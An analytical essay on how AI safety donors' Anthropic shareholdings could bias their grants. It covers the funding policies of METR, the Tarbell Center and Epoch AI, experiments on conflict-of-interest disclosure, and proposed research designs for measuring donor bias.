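One objection to the prediction is that Anthropic's staff disagree with one another. The company employs thousands of people, and some who dislike its recent decisions could fund its critics, just as drug company employees donate to groups that criticise the drug industry. The critic accepts this but says the effect needs only enough agreement among staff to shift their total giving. But the staff are so rich that even a minority could make a large difference. If 1% of the $23 billion that staff have pledged went to protest groups, those groups would receive $230 million before any matching, more than 150 times what Tallinn and Moskovitz gave PauseAI Global in 2026.

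People who leave a lab can also keep shares they have already earned. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned over safety and joined the protest on listing day, might be able to fund such protests if he still has shares, but nobody has reported whether he does.

Anthropic's leaders may also be more open to a slowdown than their critics assume. The company has said it would expect to slow or pause if other leading developers did so in a way everyone could verify. A founder who holds this view might pay for research on verification or for a treaty campaign aimed at all the labs. But the view gives them no reason to support a group demanding that Anthropic stop first, so PauseAI US might find it easier to raise money for its treaty work than for a picket.

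Political donations are the clearest record of what staff have chosen to fund, because American law requires campaigns to name their larger donors. Transformer found that by March 2026 Anthropic employees had given $401,250 to the campaigns of four politicians, including Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 53. These donors were willing to support legal duties for their employer, which suggests they will fund more than voluntary measures. But Anthropic had also backed SB 53, so the donations do not show whether staff would fund pressure the company opposed.

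Anthropic's early gifts are also hard to interpret. In November 2026 it promised $50 million for Bay Area nonprofits through a donor-advised fund at the San Francisco Foundation. The first $500,000 went to a food bank, a winter shelter, a toy programme and GLIDE, a local charity. None of this money funds a campaign, but the foundation belongs to Eyes on OpenAI and was one of the nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed, and it now manages charitable money from an OpenAI competitor.

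## Groups that refuse or fence off money linked to labs

Several groups that test AI models or report on AI companies have published rules about whose money they take. The rules usually bar money from the labs, and often from their employees, but allow it from foundations that own the labs' shares.

### How METR's rule tightened

METR has more reason than most groups to be strict about money linked to labs, because it publishes assessments of how well labs control their models. In 2026 it released four reviews of Anthropic's reports on its own risks, according to METR's *Updates*.

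METR used to be less strict about donations from lab employees. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, said in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that it was open to gifts from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. By March 2026 METR was refusing donations from lab executives and from anyone it worked with directly on major risk decisions, and it told Transformer that it was generally stricter in practice. It now refuses all donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees", according to METR's *Why donate?*.

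The words "at the direction of" matter because much of the money from Anthropic staff will pass through donor-advised funds. An engineer who recommends a grant from such a fund is directing it, so METR may have to ask who recommended a gift from one.

The rule doesn't cover former employees, who may own as many shares as current ones, or investors who never worked at a lab. METR thanks Schmidt Sciences, individuals from Jane Street and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) for their support. Eric Schmidt bought Anthropic shares in 2021, Jane Street bought some from FTX's estate, and most of SFF's money comes from Tallinn.

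METR does not name Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures among its funders, which weakens Bass's (2026) argument that METR depends on Anthropic shares held by Good Ventures. The list ends with "many others", so it doesn't rule out a link. But it also includes the Pew and Packard foundations, whose fortunes long predate the labs, and the British government's AI Security Institute, so METR would probably survive a crash in Anthropic's share price.

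METR refuses money from the labs but still depends on their goodwill. AI companies give it access to their models and large amounts of free use that it would otherwise have to buy. It needs this access to do its job, and a company annoyed by a report could become less helpful. METR promises that if it can't remove a conflict of interest, it will disclose the conflict in the relevant report.

The policy could have left METR short of money for hiring. Barnes wrote that METR competes with labs for researchers and that fundraising limits whom it can hire. Yet in August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. A new group without METR's reputation would find it much harder to turn down money from the richest people in its field.

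### Groups that take lab money, and groups without a rule

Apollo Research also tests models for dangerous behaviour, but it charges labs the market rate. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in older industries. Apollo won't accept fees that depend on the result, or separate grants and investments from organisations it evaluates. It also recuses any employee with a financial interest in the company being tested. These rules guard well against bribery, but they do little to stop an evaluator from going easy on a lab in the hope of another contract, a problem that company auditors have too.

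Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, has worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. It looks for projects in which it keeps full editorial control, and it promises to disclose any industry sponsorship. But it depends more on a grantmaker, Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $48 million in donations from Coefficient Giving since 2022, roughly 96% of the total amount listed. Nearly half of that came from a single $22.7 million grant in October 2026.

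Epoch AI also invests some of its own money in AI and semiconductor stocks. It gives the same reason as Tallinn, that the shares pay off when its work matters most. So a recipient can have a direct financial interest in the industry it studies, whoever its donors are. Epoch doesn't campaign for or against any policy, but a gloomy forecast from it could in principle lower the value of its own reserves.

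In March 2026 *Transformer* found that three other groups, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI, had no published policy on gifts from lab employees. None appears to have announced one since. The lack of a policy matters least for MIRI, since few lab employees are likely to fund its campaign for a halt. The other two do technical research, and its readers might reasonably want to know whether Anthropic's engineers paid for it.

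The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, has refused corporate money, including from the tech industry, since mid-2022, according to Longterm Wiki. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began, reportedly went further and for a time avoided Open Philanthropy's money, although it had accepted about $1.5 million on the funder's recommendation in 2022. Nobody has said publicly which conflict of interest worried the centre. Its founder, Paul Christiano, had once shared a house with Karnofsky, so the concern may have been favouritism between friends rather than Anthropic.

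### Journalists and their funders' shares

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism publishes *Transformer* and pays for early-career reporters to work at outlets such as Bloomberg, *Time* and *The Guardian*. It refuses contributions from frontier labs and, at present, personal donations from their employees. It also refuses anonymous gifts above $10,000, which makes the ban harder to evade.

The Tarbell Center does accept money from foundations. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, SFF and the Future of Life Institute among the center's funders. SFF also offered to match up to $200,000 of other people's donations, according to the Tarbell Center (2025).

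In September 2026 Tarbell sent back $28,650 it had raised through the donation site Manifund, because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, the former FTX executive who pleaded guilty to fraud. Tarbell is therefore willing to give up money over its source, but this sum was fairly small and the objection was to a person's criminal record. It would lose far more money by giving up its grants from Coefficient and SFF.

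Critics have attacked the foundation money anyway. In late 2025 NBC News ran a story by a reporter whom Tarbell was paying, about OpenAI's legal demands to nonprofits. OpenAI complained that the Future of Life Institute, one of the nonprofits in the story, helped to fund Tarbell. NBC then added a disclosure, according to *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025). Tarbell told Tani that it kept a "strict firewall" between its funding and its fellows' work, and people at several host newsrooms said their own editors supervised the fellows. Tarbell also says it does not choose fellows for their ideology, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*.

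OpenAI did not show that the funding had changed the story, but it was right about the missing disclosure, and NBC would have lost nothing by including the notice from the start. Tani thinks the fellows have produced good work, but still advises editors to think carefully about reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view. The following September, Crozier (2026) took the accusation further in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, linking such groups to Anthropic itself.

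*Transformer*'s *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025) bars staff from owning funds that specialise in AI or shares in companies they cover, but lets them own broad index funds. A reporter married to someone at an AI company can't cover that company. The publication discloses its funders when it writes about them, but does not disclose friendships.

In its March 2026 article on Anthropic's charitable wealth, *Transformer* named Coefficient Giving as its main funder and disclosed that one of the people mentioned had donated to Tarbell. After publication, it added that Longview Philanthropy, which the article also discussed, was a Tarbell donor. The article described Moskovitz as Coefficient's biggest funder but did not mention that he had invested in Anthropic.

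Vox's Future Perfect has handled this better by telling readers, in articles about Anthropic, that James McClave, an early investor in the company, helps fund Future Perfect through his BEMC Foundation. Its writers also disclose their own donations to organisations they write about, according to Vox's staff page *Kelsey Piper*. Readers learn from disclosures like the one about McClave what the funder owns, which is the fact that could bias the coverage.

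### From a share to a grant

An early investor could give Anthropic shares to a foundation, which could then sell $20 million of them on the stock market and send the cash to a research group that an adviser recommends. Epoch's large grant in October was about this size, though it probably did not come from Anthropic shares, which were hard to sell before the listing.

No rule described so far would stop this grant. METR's test is whether a lab employee gave the money or directed the gift, and neither the foundation nor the adviser works for a lab. Tarbell's ban covers companies and their staff. Coefficient Giving's conflict policy covers its staff's ties and investments, but not its donors' holdings.

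Anthropic requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. That rule probably wouldn't stop the grant either, because the research group would own no Anthropic shares and receive no fee from the company. Anthropic could extend the rule to groups whose next grant depends on its share price, but that would exclude many of the best-qualified reviewers.

The table applies three groups' published wording to money that began as Anthropic shares.

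| Who gives the money | METR | Tarbell Center | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic itself | Refused | Refused | Accepted for contracts |
| A current employee, directly | Refused | Refused | No published ban |
| A donor-advised fund, on an employee's recommendation | Refused | Unclear | No published ban |
| A pooled fund that employees pay into, whose managers choose the group | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
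| A former employee | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| An outside investor's foundation | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Pooled funds may be the biggest gap. METR already accepts money from Longview's pooled funds, and Longview is one of the advisers that Anthropic's staff are likely to use. If a hundred employees each give $1 million to a pooled fund and its managers pick METR, none of them has directed a gift to METR. This protects METR from pressure by any single employee, but its budget is still at risk if all hundred employees' donations depend on the same share price.

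How much that matters depends on how much of a foundation's wealth is in one lab and how much of a group's income comes from that foundation. If a quarter of the foundation's wealth is in one lab and the lab's share price halves, the foundation loses an eighth of its wealth. If it then cuts all its grants in proportion, a group that gets 96% of its income from the foundation loses 12% of its budget and would have to freeze hiring. A group that gets 10% of its income there loses about 1%, which it would hardly notice.

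Banning money from all foundations that own lab shares would exclude too many donors. The Ford Foundation bought some of FTX's Anthropic stake, and almost any endowment with a broad share fund owns part of Google and Microsoft. A recipient could instead ask each large donor whether more than, say, 5% of its assets are in a single lab, and cap its income from donors who answer yes. Groups that depend on Coefficient would need either several years to meet such a cap or much smaller budgets.

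### What experiments found about disclosure

Newsrooms, grantmakers and campaigners rely on disclosure because it is easy and lets everyone keep their money. But psychologists have found that disclosure can make biased advice worse.

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published the best-known experiment in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Volunteers briefly saw six jars of coins from a few feet away and estimated the value of each, earning more for accuracy. Advisers who had seen the jars up close, and knew that each held between $10 and $30, gave them suggestions. The researchers paid some advisers more when the volunteer's estimate was accurate, and the others more when it was too high. They disclosed the second arrangement to only some of the volunteers.

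Advisers with no conflict suggested $16.48 on average, those with a hidden conflict $20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict $24.16. Volunteers who were warned of the conflict trusted the advice less, estimating $6.02 below it on average, compared with $3.35 for volunteers who didn't know about it. But this extra $2.67 reduction was smaller than the extra $4 the advisers had added. The warned volunteers ended up with higher estimates, made larger errors and earned less.

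The researchers suggested two reasons. An adviser may exaggerate more to make up for the distrust he expects, and he may also feel entitled to exaggerate because the other person has had fair warning.

A grant meeting could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a grant officer tells her colleagues that she has close friends at Anthropic, then says that a group planning to picket it looks weak. Because she has disclosed the friendships, she may feel free to judge the group more harshly. Her colleagues know they should discount her opinion, but not by how much. Coefficient Giving's lawyers sometimes decide that it is enough to disclose a conflict of interest to the people who approve a grant. The coin-jar experiment gives a reason to doubt that.

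*The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing looked like an accusation. The pressure fell when a third party disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private. A grantmaker could easily use both findings by having the legal team announce the conflict and letting the approvers submit their scores separately.

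Disclosure works better when advisers can get rid of the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to take on a conflict, and found that many avoided one because they would have to disclose it. Sah also found in 2019 that disclosure could reduce bias among advisers, such as doctors, with a strong professional norm of putting the client first.

All of this evidence comes from experiments on advisers dealing with strangers, mostly for small sums, and nobody has run a similar experiment on AI safety donors. The 2014 result fits their situation best. Until Anthropic listed, donors who disclosed shares often couldn't easily sell them. Once the restrictions on selling end, donors who have to publish a large stake every year will also have to explain why they still own it.

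### What donors could change

Publishing a list of shareholdings lets outsiders compare a donor's holdings with their grants, but it doesn't by itself close any of the four channels through which shares could influence a grant. The donor still has the same money at stake, the same friends and the same access to lose. The list is easy to produce, though opponents can use it against grantees, as OpenAI's lawyers might have done in 2025.

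Donors and research groups have disclosed only some details of their AI investments. Tallinn discusses his Anthropic investment openly but has not published its size. Moskovitz and Tuna have not named the nonprofit that received their Anthropic stake. Epoch tells readers that it owns AI stocks but not which ones. Political groups have disclosed even less. Public First Action, a campaign group that Anthropic supports, has passed at least $5.5 million to political committees without naming the donors, according to Transformer.

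Selling the shares and spreading the money across other investments goes further, because it removes both financial motives, though not friendship or loyalty. The main drawback is that the donor misses any further rise in the share price. A donor who accepts Tallinn's insurance argument would also lose that protection. No large AI safety donor has announced a complete sale of its Anthropic shares.

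Lab employees who plan to donate face a similar choice. One proposal is for labs to pay their safety staff entirely in cash. This would remove the conflict of interest at little cost to the staff if their total pay stayed the same, but if it fell, safety jobs would become less attractive than jobs making models more powerful. One Anthropic employee considered irrevocably committing all his shares to charity but decided against it, because he thought they didn't affect his decisions much and that he could put the money to good use.

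Independent regranting means letting someone else choose the recipients. This addresses the influence of the donor's friendships and loyalties. It also lets him tell a lab that complains about a grant that he didn't choose it, which should help him keep his access to the lab. It does less to address his financial interest, because his shares can still influence the choice if he can cut next year's budget after seeing this year's grants. Tallinn uses a version of this through SFF, where he keeps the final say, and Moskovitz joined him there in 2026.

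Regranters' ties to labs need checking too. On Manifund, Marius Hobbhahn recommended a $10,000 grant to Tarbell and praised its reporters, several of whom had interviewed him. He disclosed the interviews and gave sensible reasons for the grant, but he also runs Apollo Research, which labs pay for evaluations, so he had ties to both the journalists and the companies they cover. A donor who wants regranters without any ties to the field will have to accept people who know less about it.

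A donor could also commit money in advance. He might pay $25 million into a fund for campaigns against labs, to be spent over five years, and give up any right to take it back. If the fund supported a picket of Anthropic in the third year, he could not cut it off, even if his shares had fallen or his contacts were angry. This would protect the money as long as the fund held cash instead of lab shares. He could still be biased when deciding how large the fund should be and who should run it.

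The drawback of this arrangement is that the donor can't stop paying if a campaign becomes reckless or incompetent. Multi-year grants are common, and Open Philanthropy made one to OpenAI in 2017. But no large donor appears to have promised a fixed sum for campaigns against the labs before knowing which lab the campaigns would target.

If there were more funders, as Coefficient Giving has asked for, a group that one donor rejected could try another, and its survival wouldn't depend on the price of a single donor's shares. Each donor's conflict of interest would remain. Of the groups here, METR has come closest to this arrangement. But raising money from many people takes staff time, and some donors dislike the effort. Marcus Abramovitch, who gave to Tarbell through Manifund, wrote that he was "not a fan of trying very hard for non-OP dollars", meaning money from anyone but Open Philanthropy.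 He thought groups competing in this way could leave the whole movement worse off.

The new funders' wealth would also need to come from different sources. If most of them are Anthropic employees, a group with fifty donors could depend more on Anthropic's share price than a group funded only by Moskovitz, whose fortune came mostly from Facebook.

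## What the cases show when set side by side

The table compares the main donors by the lab shares they hold, how those shares could influence them, the rules that separate the shares from their grants, and their record of funding adversarial campaigns. It includes the Future of Life Institute for comparison because the institute's own accounts show no lab shares.

| Donor | Lab shares | Most exposed channel | Firewall | Adversarial groups funded |
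|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | Anthropic, held personally, size unpublished | Personal gain, giving budget | Outside recommenders, but he has the final say | About $5.5 million to eight groups, 2024–26 |
| Moskovitz and Tuna | Anthropic, perhaps $3–9 billion, in an unnamed nonprofit | Giving budget | They can't profit personally | About $1 million to two groups in 2026 |
| Coefficient Giving's staff | Unknown; they may own individual stocks | Friendships, access | Recusal decided case by case | No known grant to a protest group |
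| Macroscopic Ventures | Anthropic, size unpublished | Giving budget | None known | None known |
| Anthropic's founders and staff | Anthropic, worth well over $100 billion | All four | None on their personal giving | Too early to tell |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of OpenAI | Giving budget, shared directors | Oversight by two attorneys general | $450,000 to PICO California, a member of a coalition opposing OpenAI |
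| Future of Life Institute | None in its own accounts | Tallinn's seat on its board | Refuses AI companies' money | $200,000 to PauseAI US in 2026 |

The donors with Anthropic shares differ widely in how much confrontation with the labs they fund. Tallinn has a large personal stake and has funded more of it than any other donor in the table. Macroscopic bought shares in the same round and has no known grant to a campaigning group.

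### Two shareholders and one protest group

Elmore's fundraising allows the closest comparison. In 2023 Open Philanthropy turned her down, but the Lightspeed programme gave her a grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) says Tallinn was the largest funder of a Lightspeed round that ran alongside its own, so his money probably helped start the group that became PauseAI US. In 2024 the group also received early advances through SFF.

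Tallinn and Moskovitz both personally owned Anthropic shares at the time, so the shares alone can't explain why money from only one of them reached Elmore. A more obvious difference is who made the decision. Lightspeed had its own panel of recommenders, while Open Philanthropy's staff had close ties to Anthropic and a strong preference for quiet work.

Owning shares doesn't necessarily stop a donor from funding protest, but it could reduce how much he gives. Groups that put pressure on labs received about 7% of Tallinn's part of SFF's main round in 2026, and nobody knows whether they would have received more if he had never invested.

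Tallinn's and Moskovitz's choices in that round can also be compared, because they had the same applicants and advice from the same recommenders. Just under 4% of Moskovitz's part went to PauseAI Global and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Tallinn, who still owned his shares, gave a larger proportion to campaigning groups than Moskovitz, who had given his away. This is the opposite of what one would expect if personal profit were the main influence.

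However, the gap depends heavily on which groups count as adversarial. In the same round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $1.36 million from Moskovitz and $482,000 from Tallinn for Palisade Research, which publicises experiments in which AI models misbehave. If Palisade is included, both men gave about 8% to such groups.

The two donors' choices also affected each other. *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, explains that funders with overlapping preferences split the cost under the S-process. Moskovitz may therefore have given PauseAI Global less because Tallinn was giving more. His absence from a grant also doesn't mean that he disapproved of the group. He didn't join Tallinn in funding the Centre for the Governance of AI, for example, but Good Ventures has separately given it $2.5 million.

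### How the target changes the incentive

Owning Anthropic shares gives a donor a financial reason to favor some campaigns and oppose others, depending on the target. If a campaign against Anthropic alone cut the share price by 20%, a $9 billion stake would lose $1.8 billion. A successful campaign against OpenAI might send some of its customers to Anthropic and raise the price by 5%, a gain of $450 million. A worldwide halt might cut the price by 70%, a loss of $6.3 billion. These percentages are invented, but a successful campaign against Anthropic or a worldwide halt should reduce the stake's value, while a successful campaign against OpenAI will often increase it.

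Campaigns against OpenAI don't all affect Anthropic in the same way. A lawsuit over OpenAI's nonprofit origins has little bearing on Anthropic, which didn't start as a nonprofit, but a campaign that used OpenAI's mistakes to win strict limits on every lab would hurt Anthropic too.

The likelihood of success matters as much as the size of the loss. If a grant raised the chance of a worldwide halt by one in 100,000, the expected loss on the stake would be $63,000. A grant of the same size that raised the chance of the narrower success against Anthropic by one in 1,000 would carry an expected loss of $1.8 million, so a shareholder could comfortably fund the more radical group while refusing to fund the more practical one.

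A campaign's target can also help show which channel is influencing a donor. A donor protecting a personal fortune would most fear a halt to AI development, if he thought one could happen. A donor who saw AI shares as insurance, as Tallinn does, would object more to a campaign that weakened only Anthropic than to a halt. So would a donor who had friends at Anthropic or feared losing access to it.

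Tallinn's grants to PauseAI Global and MIRI are therefore evidence against the greed channel, but they are much weaker evidence about the other three channels because neither group singles out Anthropic.

The OpenAI Foundation has the opposite incentive, since a campaign against Anthropic could make its own shares more valuable. If shares strongly influenced grants, the foundation should be more willing than Anthropic's shareholders to fund such a campaign, and less willing than they are to fund one against OpenAI. But friendship and loyalty would produce the same pattern, because most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board in early 2026.

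### What a $200,000 grant could cost

The couple's gift of their shares weakens the giving-budget channel least, and this channel can be quantified. Expected wealth clearly affects grants. In 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its planned giving to GiveWell's recommended charities from $175 million to $1 billion. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* quotes Coefficient as attributing the increase mainly to "growing expectations of future giving from Good Ventures and other funders". Coefficient did not mention Anthropic in that passage. But if expectations of future wealth can add $825 million to one year's planned grants, a fall in those expectations can presumably reduce grants.

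Suppose a group asks for $200,000, the sum that the Future of Life Institute gave PauseAI US. It wants a policy that would cut the value of Anthropic's shares by 30%. The expected loss to the nonprofit that holds them is

increase in the policy's probability × 30% × value of the shares.

If the nonprofit's shares are worth $9 billion, the policy would cost it $2.7 billion. Its expected loss would then exceed the grant if the grant raises the policy's chance of being adopted by more than one in 13,500. If the shares are worth $3 billion, the threshold is one in 4,500. Both share values are rough estimates.

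The incentive has grown quickly. When the stake was worth $500 million, the same grant had to raise the probability of the policy by more than one in 750 for the expected loss to exceed the grant. By June 2026 Anthropic was worth $965 billion, according to Fortune (2026), nearly 16 times as much as in March 2025, and its value rose again at the listing. A grant officer who ignored the shares in good conscience in 2023 could still have reason to consider them now.

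A chance of one in 13,500 is hard to judge directly, so it helps to start from the whole movement. Suppose all campaigns for the policy together cost $20 million and have a 1% chance of success. A $200,000 grant pays for a hundredth of that effort, so its proportional share of the chance is one in 10,000. The expected loss on the shares would be $270,000 if they are worth $9 billion, which is more than the grant, and $90,000 if they are worth $3 billion. For a group of this size, the loss is neither negligible nor overwhelming.

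### Why a donor might accept the loss

A donor who wants the policy should compare these costs with what the policy is worth to him. The grant is worthwhile if

value of the policy > (grant ÷ increase in probability) + loss on the shares if the policy passes.

If a grant has a one in 10,000 chance of success, the donor would need to make 10,000 such grants, at a total cost of $2 billion, to expect one success. A donor without shares should therefore make the grant if the policy is worth more than $2 billion to him. On the higher estimate, owning shares raises that threshold by $2.7 billion, to $4.7 billion.

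Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone, and that the policy would make this noticeably less likely, should pass either test easily. He loses the $2.7 billion only if the policy passes, in which case he gets what he campaigned for. He will also have less need for the safety research the money would have funded.

This reasoning suits a donor who cares only about AI. Moskovitz and Tuna also fund global health, and slowing the labs doesn't reduce the need for malaria bed nets. A loss of $2.7 billion would equal almost three years of grants to GiveWell's charities at the new, higher level. A donor with several causes can therefore hesitate for unselfish reasons, even over a policy they think is good.

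The formula also implies that the more likely a campaign is to work, the stronger a shareholder's financial reason to refuse it. If a $200,000 grant has a one in a million chance of making the difference, a donor without shares would need to value the policy at $200 billion to justify the grant, and owning shares raises that figure by only about 1%. If the chance is one in 1,000, owning shares raises the required value from $200 million to $2.9 billion.

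This makes Tallinn's record somewhat less reassuring. If he thought PauseAI Global was unlikely to succeed but worth trying, his shares gave him little reason to turn it down. A large grant to a campaign he expected to succeed would be better evidence that he can ignore his shares.

Bias is a problem even for a donor who accepts the argument for taking the loss, because he has to estimate both the policy's value and how much a grant would raise its chances. Suppose that without bias he would value the policy at $5 billion and estimate that the grant raises its chances by one in 10,000. His threshold is then $4.7 billion, so he should pay. If he comes to think the grant raises the chances by only one in 20,000, the threshold rises to $6.7 billion and he should refuse. Both estimates are reasonable, so he would tell the applicant, and believe, that the campaign was unlikely to work, perhaps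 without ever thinking about his shares.

On the other hand, refusing small grants would do little to protect a donor's fortune. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked several people how likely it was that Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs would lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One relayed Claude's estimate of 10% and thought the true figure was higher. At 10%, the expected loss from such a crash on a $9 billion stake is $720 million, more than 2,500 times the expected loss from the $200,000 grant.

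A nonprofit worried about its budget would do far better to sell some of its shares. Like most early shareholders, it probably can't sell freely until the spring of 2027. If it still holds all its shares a year later, its trustees are evidently willing to accept a large risk that the price will fall, and they would find it hard to cite the budget as a reason for turning down a protest group.

### Evidence from other foundations

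Foundations owned shares in companies that their grantees opposed long before AI labs existed. The Rockefeller Family Fund, whose money came from Standard Oil, helped pay for a Columbia University journalism project that published articles in 2015 on what Exxon had known about climate change. The fund still owned ExxonMobil shares then, and announced only in March 2016 that it would sell them. ExxonMobil accused the fund of paying for a conspiracy against the company. OpenAI later had similar suspicions about its critics' donors.

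The fund's case, like Tallinn's, shows that shareholders can pay for attacks on companies they partly own. But oil shares were a small part of the fund's investments, so it had much less to lose than a foundation whose wealth depends on one company.

*Global Health Philanthropy and Institutional Relationships* (Stuckler, Basu and McKee, 2011) examined several of the largest health foundations and found that some owned shares in food and drug companies that stood to gain from the foundations' grants. A safety donor with Anthropic shares is in a similar position. However, the study does not estimate what the foundations would have funded without the shares.

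A larger statistical study, *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand and colleagues, 2021), compared giving by companies' own foundations with public comments on proposed American federal regulations from 2003 to 2016. Shortly after a company's foundation gave money to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company. Its comments were also more similar to the company's than other nonprofits' comments were.

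That result is more worrying for groups that will depend on Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund than for those that Tallinn supports, since he doesn't run the company. Researchers could use the same method in AI safety, comparing what nonprofits write about Anthropic's policies before and after they receive money from its shareholders. Grant records alone can't show whether the nonprofits' criticism becomes milder, but this comparison could.

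### What grant records could show

A direct test would be a difference-in-differences design, which would compare the grants of donors with and without lab shares, before and after the first group bought them. If the portion of grant money going to adversarial groups rose by five percentage points among donors without shares and by one point among donors with them, the estimated effect of owning shares would be a four-point reduction. This comparison accounts for anything that affected both groups alike, such as rising alarm about AI.

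The first step is to classify the grants. One author went through the websites of all 89 organisations that SFF recommended for funding in 2025 and found that 86% of the money went to AI (*SFF 2025 funding by cause area*). Sorting groups by which labs they press and how hard would take more judgement. Two people could sort the groups separately, without seeing who funded them, then publish the results both with and without doubtful cases such as Palisade.

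A bigger obstacle is that Tallinn, Moskovitz and Macroscopic bought their shares in May 2021, while groups such as PauseAI began to organise only in 2023. None of the eight campaigning groups that Tallinn has supported appears on SFF's list for 2021, 2022 or 2023. These donors had no protests against frontier labs to fund before they bought their shares, so nobody can say whether the purchase changed their behaviour.

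There are also very few donors to compare. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of the field's grantmakers, lists eight that gave about $554 million in total in 2025. About 86% of that came from Coefficient Giving, SFF, Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences, each of which either invested early in Anthropic or has a main donor who did. The other four are Longview Philanthropy, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund. They are a poor comparison group because at least three have taken money from Tallinn.

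Thousands of grants would not make up for having only eight donors, because each donor's grants reflect the same staff, beliefs and lawyers. Suppose researchers ranked the eight by the proportion of their money that went to adversarial groups. There are 70 ways to choose four funders out of eight, so if shares made no difference, the four with ties to Anthropic shares would take the bottom four places by luck one time in 70, or 1.4% of the time. That is below the 5% threshold researchers usually use.

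The ranking would have to be almost perfect to meet that standard. If one of the four share-linked funders ranked above two funders without share links, a result at least that strong would occur by chance 5.7% of the time. SFF gave about 8% of its 2025 main round to campaigning groups, so it could easily rank that high. The result would then miss the standard even if shares had strongly influenced the other three.

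Even a clear result could have other explanations. Donors may have bought the shares and chosen their grants because they believed in careful labs. Coefficient is also far larger than the rest and has attracted political attention that a small fund would not. Some people also think the protest groups are bad at their work. A commenter on *Where I am donating in 2024*, who was seeking donations for another organisation, wrote that PauseAI US probably did more harm than good.

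### Better tests

Lightcone Commons, a new grant platform from Habryka's organisation, could supply better data. Several donors consider the same applicants there, with advice from the same evaluators, and the platform aims to run a round every three months. For the first round, its announcement tentatively lists $10 million from Tallinn, if others match it, and about $5 million from Moskovitz. If the platform published each evaluator's recommendations beside what each donor gave, outsiders could check over repeated rounds whether shareholders cut recommended grants to Anthropic's critics more than other donors did.

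It is less effective at shielding campaigns from donors' influence than as a source of data. Donors have "full control" and need not commit any money in advance, according to its website, Lightcone Commons. A donor who disliked an evaluator's support for protest could follow a different evaluator or leave.

Because there are few donors to study, an experiment could instead study the people who assess applications. Researchers would write a proposal for a campaign against a lab's safety record, naming Anthropic in half the reviewers' copies and OpenAI in the other half. Both versions would describe the same conduct, so a reviewer couldn't justify a lower score by saying that Anthropic behaves better. The reviewers would have to agree beforehand to assess some invented applications without being told which ones.

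Coefficient has about 70 full-time staff working on AI safety, according to the bulletin. If all of them took part, and their scores typically varied by 15 points out of 100, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of 10 points. The gap would measure any favouritism towards Anthropic among the staff, whatever its cause. To find out whether shares contribute to it, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with reviewers whose funders own no shares, and compare the gaps.

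Researchers will have another chance to study this in 2027, when the restrictions on selling end. Some early shareholders will probably sell most of their stakes while others keep them, and researchers can compare both groups' grants before and after. Unlike in 2021, there are now campaigning groups for these donors to fund or refuse. But the donors will choose whether to sell, so those who do may already be the ones most worried about the labs. Researchers could partly allow for this if donors published their holdings, and their attitude to campaigns against Anthropic, before the restrictions end.
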